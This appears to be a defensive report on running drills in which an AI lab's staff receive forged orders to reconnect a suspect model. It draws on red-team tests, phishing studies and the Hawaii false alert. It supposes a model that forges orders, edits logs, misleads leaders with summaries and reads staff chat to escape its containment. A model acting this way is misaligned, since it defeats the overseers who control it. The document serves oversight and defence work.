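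A lab could turn this story into a game by having one team play the model and choose whom to flatter, what to leave out of its reports and when to send a false order. The first few plays would probably be most useful for finding tricks the safety staff had not thought of. To learn whether a particular defence works, the lab would need a much shorter game it could repeat many times. For example, it could tell half the players why the investigators had cut off the model's access and tell the other half nothing, then count how many in each group restored it. Unlike the hospital experiments, this game would isolate the effect of the explanation.

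## What live red-team tests and mistaken drills reveal

In June 1997 a US government red team broke into the military's computer networks to test how commanders would respond. The exercise, Eligible Receiver 97, became a well-known warning about forged messages. The journalist James Adams wrote in *Foreign Affairs* in 2001 that the red team sent fake orders in a commanding general's name, until nobody in the chain of command could trust what they received. If he is right, the exercise would be the closest precedent for a forged order at an AI lab, but the declassified records do not confirm his account.

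### What the records of Eligible Receiver contain

*Exercise ELIGIBLE RECEIVER 97*, a declassified set of official briefing slides, separates the real attacks from the simulated ones. The red team simulated attacks on power and emergency phone systems in American cities, but it actually broke into many defence computers, using publicly available hacking tools. The slides list six kinds of attack on those computers: breaking in, denying service, changing data, removing data, interrupting email and disrupting phone service. "Changed data" could conceivably include altered messages, but the slides don't mention false orders or commanders doubting genuine ones.

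Martelle (2018), in *Eligible Receiver 97*, reviewed eight documents and a video that the government had released. These records show that the exercise also included physical attacks, with role-players hijacking a ship at sea. In one set of memos, a Marine general described how hard it was to tell a crime from a directed attack, and so to decide whether the police or the military should respond. Martelle doesn't mention false orders either. The government has blacked out large parts of the records, so the story about false orders could still be true, but for now it depends on later accounts.

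Much of the vivid detail comes from the attacking side. In the official video, the red team's chief targeting officer, Keith Abernethy, says, "We had the Blue Team on the run by the third day." The head of the red team, Michael Sare, made the request that got the documents released. Both men are good witnesses to what they did to the networks, but less reliable on what commanders believed when a message arrived.

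Martelle says the exercise led directly to the military's first joint cyber command, which was set up in December 1998 and later became US Cyber Command. The exercise probably deserves only part of the credit, because a real attack exposed the same weaknesses before the command was created. In February 1998, eight months after the exercise, intruders got into military computers, and the FBI traced the attack to two 16-year-olds in California. According to the slides, this incident confirmed the findings of Eligible Receiver, including that the military was poorly organised to respond.

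### Alerts that led nowhere

More recent tests are much better documented. CISA, the US agency that held the 2024 tabletop exercises with AI companies, also sends red teams into real networks for months at a time. Only a few insiders, called trusted agents, know about the test. In some tests the team hides at first, then makes itself easy to detect on purpose to see whether anyone reacts.

CISA (2023) describes a test at a large infrastructure organisation that had a "mature" approach to security and regularly tested its own defences. The red team carried out 13 actions designed to provoke a response, and the organisation reported no reaction to ten of them. In one, the team locked several administrators out of their accounts.

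CISA has since published results from four more organisations. In all five, the testers took control of the system that manages staff logins.

| Organisation | What staff or software noticed | What they did |
|---|---|---|
| Infrastructure organisation, tested in 2022 | Three of the 13 noisy actions | Isolated one computer, removed one malicious file, and reported a fake ransomware attack |
| Federal agency, tested in 2023 | Administrators found traces of the intruders | Investigated for weeks without the security team knowing |
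| Infrastructure organisation, results published in 2024 | Many signs of the intruders, once CISA had reported the weakness they used | Removed much of the intruders' access but missed most of their activity on Windows computers |
| Government organisation, results published in 2026 | Alerts rated low or medium | Did not act on them |
| Water utility, results published in 2026 | Alerts about the first break-in | Quickly isolated the affected computers |

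The last two organisations are the most useful to compare, because CISA tested them at the same time with similar methods. According to Cybersecurity Dive, false alarms had overwhelmed the analysts at the government organisation, and some were rated higher than the real alerts. The organisation had several security teams that didn't talk to each other or see each other's tools. Paganini (2026), in *CISA Red Team Fully Compromised Two Critical Infrastructure Orgs*, adds that the analysts had no written procedure for escalating a problem, so they waited when they were unsure. They looked at some alerts that the red team had caused, but couldn't work out who owned the system involved or what it did, and marked the alerts as false positives.

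Two organisations are too few to prove that procedures made the difference. Still, the analysts behaved much like OpenAI's on-call staff, who responded to an alert on 27 June 2026 by investigating what the agents were doing and letting the run continue. In both cases people saw a warning, did not understand its significance, and did not intervene. OpenAI's later 30-minute rule makes a pause the default when nobody is sure.

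Staff never see some alerts. In the test described in CISA's *Enhancing Cyber Resilience*, security software blocked the first phishing attack and raised an alert that nobody read. The organisation also had an alert for the creation of powerful new administrator accounts, but it was switched off. When the trusted agents learned of this, the organisation switched it on. The testers then repeated the action, and the alert appeared. A tabletop exercise that began with "you receive an alert" would have missed both problems.

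The testers also ran a fake ransomware attack on nine people's computers. Two reported it. Five others probably just restarted their machines, and one kept closing the program and carried on working. An engineer who gets a strange order could likewise ignore it and tell nobody. The model would stay disconnected, but the lab wouldn't know that someone was trying to free it.

### Attackers who read the responders' messages

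In 2023 CISA ran an unannounced red-team test on a large federal agency. The agency did much of its incident response on a separate network, but staff still discussed active investigations using accounts on the compromised one. The testers could also see administrators searching for their software, so they reinstalled it elsewhere. Five months in, CISA told the security team about the test and began working with them, which is a planned stage of such tests. At that point the agency did not appear to be actively investigating the intrusion.

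According to Paganini, the testers at the government organisation in the 2026 report read the security team's emails to find out whether anyone had noticed them, then recorded keystrokes and took screenshots on the analysts' computers to make sure.

British regulators have found similar problems in banks and insurers. In their CBEST programme, testers imitate likely attackers on the live systems of important financial firms. The Bank of England's *2023 CBEST thematic* (2023) lists insecure or easily accessible systems for tracking and escalating incidents among the common gaps. The Bank's *2024 CBEST thematic* (2024) warned that a lack of communication channels during an incident can let attackers watch a firm coordinate its response. The regulators do not say how many firms had either problem.

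Eavesdropping is dangerous for an AI lab partly because it makes forged messages more convincing. Someone who has read the investigators' messages knows which engineer is on call, what the head of safety asked for that afternoon and which words the team uses for the model's restrictions. They can then use all of these details in a forged order to restore access. The federal agency's separate network was the right idea, but it failed because people kept using the familiar one. A lab can test for this in a drill by announcing that the main chat system is compromised and then watching where people go to discuss it.

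The water utility's test shows that an attacker may need to forge very little. Its staff responded well to the first break-in, but the testers later took over an application that had permission to read, write and send email for every employee. Neither report on the test mentions the testers sending anyone a false order. A real attacker with that access could have written to the engineer from the head of safety's account. The engineer would find nothing wrong with the address, and the attacker would also receive any reply asking for confirmation, but out-of-band verification would still work.

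An attacker can also get hold of a leader's account more simply, by calling the helpdesk and posing as the leader. The Bank of England's *2025 CBEST Thematic* (2025) reports helpdesks that made little or no effort to check who was calling. It also includes a warning from Britain's National Cyber Security Centre about Scattered Spider, a criminal group that has persuaded helpdesk staff to reset passwords and login codes. Even if a lab trained every engineer to be careful with orders, its helpdesk could still give an impostor the head of safety's login. The helpdesk has no authority over the model, so a lab planning a drill could easily leave it out.

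The federal agency's investigators also trusted evidence that the testers had altered. The testers had changed the dates on their files, so the investigators misjudged when the break-in had happened. Packet captures (recordings of network traffic) were also unreliable because staff made them on computers that the testers already controlled. At a lab, an engineer checking a story during an incident and the people reviewing the response afterward would both depend heavily on logs. If the model under investigation can edit those logs, they may support the forged order.

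### Weaknesses that managers had accepted

At the infrastructure organisation in CISA's 2024 report, the security team had warned managers about outdated software on a web server, but the managers accepted the risk. The team then started a programme that invited outsiders to look for vulnerabilities, and one of them broke in through that software. This persuaded the managers to support a protective filter, but staff set it to watch for attacks without blocking them. CISA's testers found a tool for controlling the server left behind by the earlier break-in and used it to get in.

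The first test proved the danger and got the managers' attention, but the organisation still ended up with a fix that didn't work and an extra way in. The Bank of England's 2025 advice says firms should check that a fix reduces the risk as well as that someone has installed it. For a lab, this is another reason to repeat a drill after changing the rules for restoring a model.

Other organisations did more with their results. After the 2023 test, the federal agency removed over 30% of its service accounts (accounts used by software, a type the testers had exploited) and changed more than 85% of the passwords on others. It also rebuilt groups of servers from scratch. CISA says that weekly meetings between its testers and the agency's staff led to measurable improvements in response times for known techniques, though it gives no figures. Most evaluations of tabletop exercises can't show changes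 like these in what an organisation did. However, the changes were mainly to equipment and accounts, and CISA doesn't say whether staff still discussed investigations on the wrong network a year later.

The agency's security staff had already practiced against their own red teams. CISA found that they were used to catching testers who relied on particular methods, so a new team with different methods got past nearly all of their detection. Engineers whose drills always use the same kind of forged message could likewise miss other kinds. The Bank of England encourages financial firms to change testing companies between CBEST assessments, partly to get more varied techniques.

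### A drill taken for an attack

On 13 January 2018, a drill led to a phone alert telling people across Hawaii that a ballistic missile was on its way. The Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which oversees the US alert systems, investigated and published a detailed timeline, and the state's emergency management agency published its own.

| Time | What happened |
|---|---|
| 8:05 a.m. | A night-shift supervisor at the state agency starts an unannounced drill by phoning the day shift and posing as the military's Pacific Command. The recording begins and ends with "exercise, exercise, exercise" but also includes the sentence "This is not a drill". |
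| 8:07 | One officer selects the live alert and clicks to confirm it. |
| 8:09 | The governor learns that the alert is false. |
| 8:10 | Officials confirm with Pacific Command that there is no missile. |
| 8:12 | The agency cancels the alert, which stops it from reaching more phones but tells nobody that it was a mistake. |
| 8:20 | The agency posts a correction on social media. |
| 8:45 | A correction finally goes out to phones, 38 minutes after the alert. |

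The officer who sent the alert said they had heard "This is not a drill" but not the word "exercise". Colleagues who heard the same call understood that it was practice. The day-shift supervisor had thought the drill was for the departing night shift, so wasn't in place to supervise. The software required confirmation before sending the alert, but only from the same officer, who had already mistaken the drill for a real event. The agency later required two people to send an alert.

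The call that began the drill counts as a forged message here because the supervisor pretended to speak for Pacific Command. A lab's drill would use the same kind of impersonation. Calling Pacific Command back would have exposed the pretence, but officials contacted it only after the alert had gone out. An officer who believes that a missile is minutes away has a good reason not to stop and call, but the engineer does not, because an order to restore access can wait.

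The agency had also never prepared for a false alert. It knew within about two minutes that the alert was false, but it had no correction ready and no procedure for sending one. A lab that practises stopping a model should also practise announcing that the stop was a mistake. Otherwise, a forger could use the confusion after a false alarm to send a fake "all clear".

On 9 November 1979, screens at NORAD, the joint US and Canadian air defence command, and at other American command posts showed a massive Soviet missile attack. Fighter aircraft took off, and so did the president's emergency command plane, without the president. The alarm lasted about six minutes, though the public record gives fewer exact times than for Hawaii. The US General Accounting Office, which audits the government for Congress, reported in 1981 that test data simulating an attack had got into the live warning computers.

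Checking the radars and satellites that would have detected real missiles showed that the alarm was false, because they had detected none. Agreement between command posts was very weak evidence, because their screens all depended on the same computers at NORAD, much as the familiar faces at Arup all came from the same fraudsters. NORAD then moved its testing to a separate facility so that practice data could no longer reach the live system. In Hawaii, by contrast, the officer could choose between the test and the real alert in the same program.

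### An attack taken for a drill

The opposite mistake is to treat something real as practice. On 11 September 2001, air traffic controllers in Boston phoned the military to report a hijacked plane. The military unit had an exercise scheduled that day, and according to the 9/11 Commission, the person who took the call asked, "Is this real-world or exercise?" The controller said it was real, and the unit began to respond. Asking took a few seconds and worked because the controller answered honestly.

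An attacker could pass off a real incident as a drill. Suppose the engineer's monitoring software reports that the disconnected model is trying to reach the internet, and a message arrives that appears to come from the safety team: "That's this week's red-team exercise. Please don't escalate, or you'll spoil the results." The message explains the alarm and gives the engineer a considerate reason to tell nobody. The more often a lab runs drills, the more believable such a message becomes. Some employees in one of the phishing studies already assumed that any suspicious email at work was a test.

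A drill could also hide a real attack. Staff expect odd orders and strange behavior from colleagues during a drill, so they may assume the attack is part of it. An attacker would need to know the date, but a model with access to staff calendars or chat might find it there. The model could then send its own order to restore its access during the drill, and an engineer might press the real button thinking it was a dummy. Observers might record the mistake as a useful finding before anyone noticed that the model had access again.

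Red teams have a routine for this, called deconfliction, in which defenders who find something suspicious ask the trusted agents whether it belongs to the test. CISA's testers used it at the federal agency to distinguish their own activity from signs of a possible real intruder. A lab could do the same if the engineer contacted the trusted agents through a channel not supplied by the message. But the engineer has to know that such people exist, and in an unannounced test most staff aren't supposed to know that anything is happening. A lab can solve this by keeping someone on call, even when no test is running, who can say whether an event is a test.

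Until the engineer has an answer, the safest course is to treat the alarm as real and the order to restore as false. This rule suits the engineer because the lab can reconnect the model in the morning if the alarm was a drill. It would have worked badly in Hawaii, where treating the call as real meant frightening a whole state.

### What these tests leave out

Few organisations publish the results of live tests, and those that do are not a random sample. Most of the organisations in CISA's reports asked for the test, so they may take security more seriously than others or have had a particular reason to worry. CISA also chooses which tests to write up, and may be less likely to pick those in which the defenders caught the testers quickly. CBEST covers only financial firms that matter to the whole British economy. Its 2025 report counts 469 successful tactics in 13 assessments but doesn't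 say how many failed, so readers can't tell what share of the testers' attempts the firms stopped.

The published reports may also make defenders look slightly worse than they were. In the 2024 report, CISA acknowledges that its testers couldn't fully see how the organisation responded to the 13 noisy actions and had no separate team of observers to help. Some staff may have noticed things that the testers' table doesn't include.

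Live tests also tend to stop before the most disruptive decision. At the same organisation, defenders discovered that the testers had got into a server that managed many other systems. In a real attack, the defenders would have had to shut it down, taking hundreds of systems offline. Instead, the trusted agents confirmed that the intruder was the red team, and the defenders were eventually told to stop blocking the testers and only watch them. It was reasonable not to halt a business for a test, but this meant the test could not show whether anyone would have ordered the shutdown, or how long they would have argued about it first.

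None of these reports describes testers sending staff a false order from a superior. The red teams forged login credentials, read private email and gained the ability to write from other people's accounts, which would be enough for an attacker to send the engineer a convincing message. A lab would have to design its own test to find out whether the engineer would obey it.

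## How to design and run a drill with forged messages

The drill below is a proposal based on evidence about fraud, phishing tests, emergency exercises and red teams. It gives the engineer two hours of practice making the decision. Participants know that it is a drill and that some messages will be false, but not which ones.

The drill's objective is narrow enough to score. The engineer should confirm through a separate channel any request that would give the suspect model more freedom or expose the investigation. If a genuine order to stop a model arrives, the engineer should still carry it out within two minutes.

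### Who takes part and what they know

Five people play themselves: the on-call engineer, a second approver, the head of safety, a colleague from the safety team and an outside evaluator. The second approver should be someone who helped train the model. Robert Saul, who manages an incident response team at Amazon Web Services, writes in the abstract of a NIST workshop talk that such people may never have taken part in an incident response, and he recommends including them in tabletop exercises.

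An exercise control team runs the drill. Its members know what is simulated and can stop the drill. Three people are enough: a director, a controller who sends the messages, and a technician who watches the lab's real systems. A separate observer writes down the times.

The head of safety needs almost no script, because an honest answer to "Did you send this?" exposes a forgery. The controller answers all calls and emails to the numbers and addresses in the forged messages, so an engineer who calls one of those numbers will reach a friendly person who confirms everything, much as the fake lawyers allegedly did for the fake chief executives.

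Before the start, each player gets a printed card. It explains that the model lost its access at six o'clock because it had copied passwords it did not need, and it gives three rules:

- Carry out an order to cut a model's access at once, and check it afterwards.
- Never restore access, close an alarm or release records on the strength of a message alone.
- If you can't reach an authorised person, leave things as they are.

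A forger could try to disguise a dangerous request as a safe one, for example "Stop the monitor, it's leaking customer data". Switching off a monitor gives the model more freedom, so the engineer has to verify the request before acting on it.

CISA's *Emergency Services Sector-Specific Tabletop Exercise Program Controller/Evaluator Handbook* (2024) offers a useful format for the messages. An inject is a piece of scenario information that a player receives at a set moment. For each inject, the planners list the time, the recipient, the controller responsible, the type, a short description and the action they expect. The handbook also has players assume that there are "neither hidden agendas nor any trick questions" and that everyone receives information at the same time. Those assumptions suit an exercise about coordinating the response to a bomb, but a drill with forged messages has to drop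 both. The director should tell players this at the briefing so that nobody feels cheated later.

### Two hours of messages

| Minute | What arrives | What it is | Correct response |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | The printed card, as the engineer takes over the shift | Genuine | Read it and ring the control team's number to make sure it works |
| 10 | A chat message from the head of safety: restore the model's access now, a customer is waiting, ring me on this mobile | Forged | Leave the access off and ring the number in the directory. Nobody answers until minute 25, so keep waiting, then report the forgery |
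| 35 | An alert that the disconnected model has tried to reach the internet | Simulated | Check that the model is still disconnected and call the second approver |
| 40 | An email from the safety colleague: it's a known bug, I checked it yesterday, you can close the alert | Forged | Keep the alert open, ring the colleague and read the original log |
| 60 | An order from the head of safety to stop a second model immediately, with no reason given | Genuine | Stop the model within two minutes, then ring back |
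| 80 | An email from the evaluator asking for the investigation's logs by midnight, at a new address | Forged | Send nothing and contact the evaluator by the agreed route |
| 100 | An order from the head of safety to restore the first model, which they confirm when the engineer rings | Genuine, but based on a misleading summary by the model | Ask what the order is based on, have the second approver read the original log, and leave the access off |
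| 120 | The director ends the drill | Genuine | Check the real systems, then hold the debrief |

At minute 10, the hard part is waiting. The engineer can call the right number in a few seconds, but must then wait 15 minutes while the customer is supposedly getting angrier, and the engineer could still call the mobile number in the message.

The engineer only has to do nothing to comply with the email about the alert, which is easy to agree to late in the evening. Calling the colleague exposes the forgery, but reading the log matters too, because a real colleague might have said the same thing and been wrong.

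The order to stop the second model is genuine but looks like a fraud, so anyone who has decided to refuse everything will fail here. To make it genuine, the control team gives the head of safety a slip describing the new danger and lets them write the order in their own words. In a later run, the genuine order should be a properly approved one to restore a model, so that staff don't learn to treat every such request as a trick.

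An attacker could learn from the logs what the investigators know, even though the evaluator's request looks the most harmless because it doesn't change the model's access. The new address is the clue that the request may be forged. The FBI's *Senior U.S. Officials Continue to be Impersonated in Malicious Messaging Campaign* (2025) describes impostors who ask almost immediately to move to another messaging app, and advises people to confirm any new contact details through a channel they have already verified.

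For the last order, the controller sends the head of safety the false summary at about minute 85. If the head of safety sees through it, the observer should record that as a success. The control team can then ask the head of safety to give the order anyway, so that the engineer still gets the practice. The ECB's *TIBER-EU Red Team Test Plan Guidance* (2025) calls similar help a "leg-up", which bank testers plan in case an attack stalls.

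The director stops the drill early if any of these things happens:

- A real incident begins, or someone falls ill or becomes distressed.
- A player is about to use a real control or contact someone outside the drill.
- A bystander takes a message for real.
- A message turns up that the control team did not send.

The last rule protects against an attacker who uses the drill as cover. Everyone should treat the stray message as a real attack until the technician has traced it.

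### Checking an order

Ringing back on a known number is the method the engineer should practise most. It takes five steps:

1. Ignore every number, link and address in the message.
2. Find the sender's number in a printed directory and dial it by hand.
3. Ask "What have you asked me to do tonight?" A person who has just woken up may say yes to almost anything if the engineer reads the order out.
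4. Ask for the reason and what it is based on.
5. Write down the time and the answers on paper, then decide.

The method fails if an attacker has stolen the phone, diverted its calls or changed the directory. Recognizing the voice adds only a little protection, because listeners in experiments by Barrington and colleagues usually mistook clones for the real speakers. *Voice clones sound realistic but not (yet) hyperrealistic* suggests that a clone may be less convincing to someone who knows the voice well, though its experiments used only unfamiliar voices. Training people to detect clones is unlikely to help much. In *Short-Term Perceptual Training Modulates Neural Responses to Deepfake Speech*, brief training changed how listeners' brains responded to AI voices but did not make the listeners better at identifying those voices.

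Software may eventually do part of this check. *CallShield* (2026) describes a system where two people store the same secret key on their phones in advance. During a call, the phones exchange four short messages hidden in the sound to prove that each holds the key. This requires no change to the telephone network. It should expose a cloned voice calling from a stranger's phone, but would help less against someone who had taken over the leader's own phone.

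Meeting in person is the best proof of identity, and a model can't imitate it. But the head of safety may be asleep across the city or working abroad. It can also be harder to question a superior face to face than by phone, so an engineer who is sure who is giving the order may ask less about the order itself.

With a digital signature, the head of safety signs the order using a private key kept on a small hardware device. The engineer's software checks the signature against the matching public key, which shows that this device signed exactly these words. The order should name the model and expire after an hour or so, because otherwise an attacker could save a genuine order and send it again in a later emergency. Malicious software on the head of safety's computer might still display one order and submit another for signing, and a valid signature doesn't show whether the head of safety was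 well informed.

Code words are easy to set up, and the FBI recommends agreeing on one with family members. In a lab they soon stop being secure, because a model that reads staff chat can learn them, just as it could learn the answer to the Ferrari question. A tired engineer might also give the word away to a caller who says, "Remind me what we agreed?" A printed list of single-use words is safer, provided the caller has to give the word first.

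### Why a second approver may add little

Requiring two people to approve a restoration may add less protection than expected. Many hospitals have long required two nurses to check high-risk drugs, with disappointing results.

Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2026) report in *Nurses’ Adherence to Double‐Checking* that nurses did required double checks anywhere from about half the time to nearly always, depending on the setting. Time pressure and the lack of a second nurse were common obstacles. Even when two nurses do check, each may rely on the other, and a junior may hesitate to question a senior. An earlier review cited in the paper found three good studies of double-checking. One linked it to significantly fewer errors, one found no link, and the third measured only how often nurses did it.

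*Oncology nurses‘ beliefs and attitudes towards the double-check of chemotherapy medications* describes a classic study that found 2.12 errors per 1,000 medications with double-checking and 2.98 with single-checking. The rate was 29% lower with double-checking, but the difference was less than one error per 1,000 medications, and the researchers doubted that it mattered clinically.

In the simulation described in *Opioid Room of Horrors*, hospital staff prepared and gave an opioid in a room with deliberate hazards. They found or avoided a median of six out of eight hazards but carried out a median of only one of the seven steps in the double check. Staff at a lab could also be skipping steps without the lab knowing it, even if its records show two approvals for every restoration.

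Two approvers catch more forged orders when they check independently. Suppose each approver misses a forged order 20% of the time. If they check separately and their mistakes are unrelated, both will miss it 4% of the time (0.2 × 0.2). If the second approver just trusts the first, the figure stays at 20%.

The two approvers should therefore do different jobs. The engineer finds out who gave the order, and the second approver checks the original records to see whether the reason for it is true. If both call the same misinformed leader, they will both get the same wrong answer.

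### When the leader is unreachable or mistaken

A lab needs to decide in advance who can approve a restoration if the head of safety doesn't answer. Google learned this from its yearly disaster tests, in which staff deliberately break systems and keep key people from helping. Communications of the ACM's *Weathering the Unexpected* describes a simulated earthquake that cut off the company's headquarters. The system for tracking approvals moved to another site, but it was useless because all the critical approvers were at headquarters, and only they could change who was allowed to approve.

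A printed list of two or three deputies in different places would solve most of this. Leaving the model disconnected when no deputy answers causes problems if the lab depends on it, for instance to monitor other models. In that case the engineer should pause the models that have lost their monitor and keep the suspect model disconnected.

A leader who has been misled is harder to deal with because every identity check succeeds, so the engineer has to question the order itself. Good questions include "What did you read?", "Who or what wrote it?" and "Has anyone looked at the original log?" They are short and polite, and a leader with a sound reason can answer them in a minute. The lab should also have a rule that a summary written by the model under investigation is never enough to restore that model's access.

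Some leaders will be annoyed that a second person must read the log, sometimes with good reason. If the head of safety has read the log and the second approver is being obstinate, a deputy can decide. But the engineer should not have to win an argument with their boss, and it is much easier to say "the rule requires a second person to read the log" than "I think the model has fooled you".

### Keeping the drill safe

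In an announced drill, every message, forged or genuine, should start and end with the word "exercise". The Cabinet Office recommends a similar header so that outsiders who come across a message don't act on it. Since all the messages carry the label, participants can't use it to tell which are forged. Nobody should add "this is not a drill" for realism, as the caller did before the Hawaii alert.

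But an attacker can copy a label or claim to be the control team. The FBI has warned that criminals pose as staff of its centre for reporting internet fraud to cheat previous victims again. Players therefore need a way to authenticate the drill. The card should include a phone number for the control team, and the director should hand out the card in person. An instruction to touch a real control is never part of the drill, whatever its label.

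The engineer practises on a dummy control panel with no connection to any real model. People write the forged messages or approve each one before it goes out. A lab may want an AI system to draft them, since it expects to face AI-written messages, but the system should not be able to send anything. Otherwise it could reach outsiders, as the models did in AISI's July test.

Keeping the plan, script and findings away from the models requires paper or a separate computer, no entries in shared calendars, and no AI assistant taking notes at planning meetings.

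Unannounced tests need consent beforehand. A lab could ask on-call staff once a year whether they agree to receive a false order at some point, and let them refuse without giving a reason. It could also tell them which subjects the messages will avoid, such as pay or a sick relative. Outside evaluators should agree through their own organisation. People who refuse may differ from those who accept, so the results may not apply to them.

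Nobody should be penalized for failing the drill. The observer can record what the on-call person did without naming them, and managers who decide on pay and promotion shouldn't see individual results. *Weathering the Unexpected* also calls for the company to fix the error instead of reprimanding someone.

### What to measure

The debrief should start straight after the drill. CISA allows no more than 30 minutes for this first discussion, which is enough for people to say what they did and why. Staff usually get a feedback form too, but their answers may be of little use. According to Domestic Preparedness, the sample form from the US emergency agency FEMA asks for opinions on eight general statements that are not tied to the exercise's goals. The observer's notes can be more useful for judging whether the drill met those goals.

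| Measure | How to calculate it | How it could mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Forgeries verified before action | Forged messages that the engineer checked by a separate channel before acting, divided by all forged messages | An engineer who ignores a message does no harm, but has not checked it either. Count these cases separately |
| Time to first challenge | Minutes from opening a message to the first question or call | A fast call to the number in the message is worthless |
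| Time to containment | Minutes from the first sign of danger until the model can no longer act | A drill that starts with a clear alert leaves out the time it takes to notice |
| Genuine orders wrongly refused | Genuine, justified orders that the engineer refused or carried out too late, divided by all such orders | One order per drill is far too few to give a rate |
| Fixes completed and retested | Problems that the lab has fixed and that did not recur in a repeat, divided by all problems found | Teams can improve the figure by reporting only easy problems |

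The misled leader's bad order doesn't belong in any of the first four rows, because the engineer can fully verify that the leader sent it and still be wrong to obey. The observer should record separately whether anyone asked what the order was based on.

The last row of the table is the one to show the company's leaders, because a lab can complete fixes within weeks but would need years to collect reliable rates.

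### How little a few drills can prove

Suppose 40% of untrained engineers obey a forged order, and a lab hopes that drills will cut this to 20%. It assigns people at random to a drilled group and an undrilled group, then sends everyone one forged order. Researchers usually want an 80% chance of detecting a real effect of the size they hope for (the "power"), and accept a 5% chance of seeing an effect when there is none (the "significance level"). The number of people needed in each group is then

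n = [1.96 × √(2 × 0.3 × 0.7) + 0.84 × √(0.4 × 0.6 + 0.2 × 0.8)]² ÷ (0.4 − 0.2)²

The 0.3 is the average of the two rates, and 1.96 and 0.84 are the standard values for 5% significance and 80% power. The answer is about 81.1, so the lab needs 82 people in each group, or 164 in all. A lab with 20 on-call engineers would have to combine its results with those from eight other labs of the same size.

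The number of people needed depends on how well the drill works. The lab would need 32 people per group if drills cut the rate from 40% to 10%, but 356 per group if they cut it only to 30%.

Testing the same 20 engineers repeatedly doesn't make up for having so few participants. One person's answers to three forged messages in an evening tend to be similar, so they provide less information than answers from three people. Engineers who receive a forged order every month will also come to expect it.

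A perfect record can also be misleading. If a lab runs 20 independent trials and nobody obeys a forged order, the true rate of obeying such orders could still be nearly 14%. At that rate, the chance of 20 successes in a row is 0.86^20, or about 5%. To show with 95% confidence that the rate is below 5%, the lab would need 59 trials without a failure, and to show that it is below 1% it would need 299.

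A lab should use its first drills to look for faults, such as a directory that an engineer can't find. Evaluators who already work inside several labs could help those labs agree on a common test and pool their figures.

### From a tabletop exercise to a secret test

*Weathering the Unexpected* recommends starting small, with a few willing teams and simple tests. In Google's first exercise, only one person found the emergency communications plan and joined the right conference call. In the next, more than 100 people found the call, and Google learned that the line could hold only 40. A lab that began with an elaborate secret test would put a lot of effort into finding problems this basic.

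The costs in this table are rough estimates for a lab with about 20 on-call engineers.

| Stage | What happens | Approximate cost | When to move on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tabletop exercise | Leaders, engineers and evaluators talk through the two-hour scenario | A morning for eight to ten people | Everyone agrees who may restore a model, and the deputies' numbers work |
| Phone drill | An engineer receives one labelled order and makes the call | Ten minutes for two people, once a month | Every on-call engineer has reached a real person by the right route |
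| Full drill | The two hours of messages, with a briefing and a debrief | About 27 hours of staff time for nine people, plus a few days of preparation | The lab has fixed the problems and repeated the parts that failed |
| Unannounced test | One forged order arrives on an ordinary shift | Several weeks of part-time planning | Repeat at irregular intervals, with a different kind of forgery |

Leaders should attend from the first stage. *Contextualizing Deepfake Threats to Organizations* (2023), a guide from US security agencies, recommends several tabletop exercises that include the executives attackers are most likely to imitate. It also describes an impostor on a video call who blamed a poor connection, suggested switching to text and then pressed the target to send money. For a good variation on the full drill, the drill's controller could pose as the lab's head of safety and use the same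 tactic.

For the unannounced test, the forged order should name a decoy model that appears on the control panel as restricted but has no connection to anything important, so that an engineer who obeys does no damage. The lab should never run such a test during a real investigation, and the control team should tell the engineer it was a test within minutes of the engineer's decision.

The ECB's *TIBER-EU Control Team Guidance* (2025), written for secret tests of banks and other financial firms, says the control team should be as small as possible and that nobody outside it should know about the test. Team members may have to sign a confidentiality agreement, partly because keeping such a secret from colleagues is awkward. The team usually includes a senior executive so that its leader can get a quick decision without telling anyone else.

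The guidance also covers what to do when the defenders detect the attack. An engineer who recognises the forged order may alert the security team, which may start shutting down systems across the company. The lab wants to observe this escalation too, so the control team should let it continue until it threatens real harm to the business or is about to involve outsiders such as the police. The team should then pause the test and reveal as little as possible.

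A full test of this kind takes a lot of staff time. The ECB's estimates for each phase add up to between 412 and 954 hours for the leader of the control team, and between 248 and 528 hours for each other member, over more than a year. Those figures are for an attack by outside testers on a financial firm's live systems, and a single forged message would need far less time. Google's exercises occupied hundreds of staff for several days, and some caused accidental outages and lost revenue.

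### Would technical limits be a better investment?

An engineer might reasonably object to drills. If a forged message can persuade one tired person to reconnect a dangerous model, the lab should change the software so that one person can't do it. A control that requires two signed approvals works at any hour, and it doesn't depend on staff remembering their training or overcoming their embarrassment about asking the boss for a signature. This looks like a much better use of money than ordinary phishing training, which achieved an improvement of only a percentage point or two in San Diego.

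The objection is right for the order in the running example. A lab that can fund only one of the two should choose the technical limit. Gruetzemacher recommends several limits of this kind, including authorisation that hardware enforces with cryptography and "circuit-breakers" that automatically cut a system off when something goes wrong. In an abstract for the same NIST workshop, Kyriakos Lambros of the security company Zenity writes that containing an AI agent means limiting what it has permission to do, as well as which part of the network it can reach. An automatic cut-off also removes one opportunity for forgery, because it acts without anyone having to send or believe a message.

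Someone still has to switch the system back on. Gruetzemacher wants circuit-breakers to reset quickly, which makes sense for the accidents he has in mind, such as automated systems that interact too fast for people to follow. After deliberate deception by a model, a quick reset would help the model, and for such cases he prescribes slower steps that require authorisation and verification. A forger would write to the people who give that authorisation.

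Better technical limits may make persuasion more important, because an attacker who loses the easy technical routes will spend more effort on the two people who hold the keys. Gruetzemacher draws on work by Vermeer and Heitzenrater, who propose security engineering that would force even a superintelligent system to rely on methods with a good chance of failing or being noticed, and human persuasion is one of those methods.

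People also work around controls that get in their way. During one of Google's tests, a data centre on backup power needed a large amount of diesel, and staff could not reach the usual approvers. Google had an emergency spending procedure, but the staff didn't know where to find it. They found an employee who offered to put the whole six-figure bill on a personal credit card. The offer was well meant, but it bypassed the company's financial controls. An engineer who can't get a second signature at night might also find a workaround, for example by borrowing a colleague's key.

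A drill can show whether this happens, which a review of the software can't. Somani and colleagues recommend that AI developers set clear procedures for escalating an incident and hold regular exercises to make sure they work. It is sensible to install the two-signature control first and then run the drill against it, with the controller trying to persuade the engineer, the second approver and the helpdesk to bypass it.
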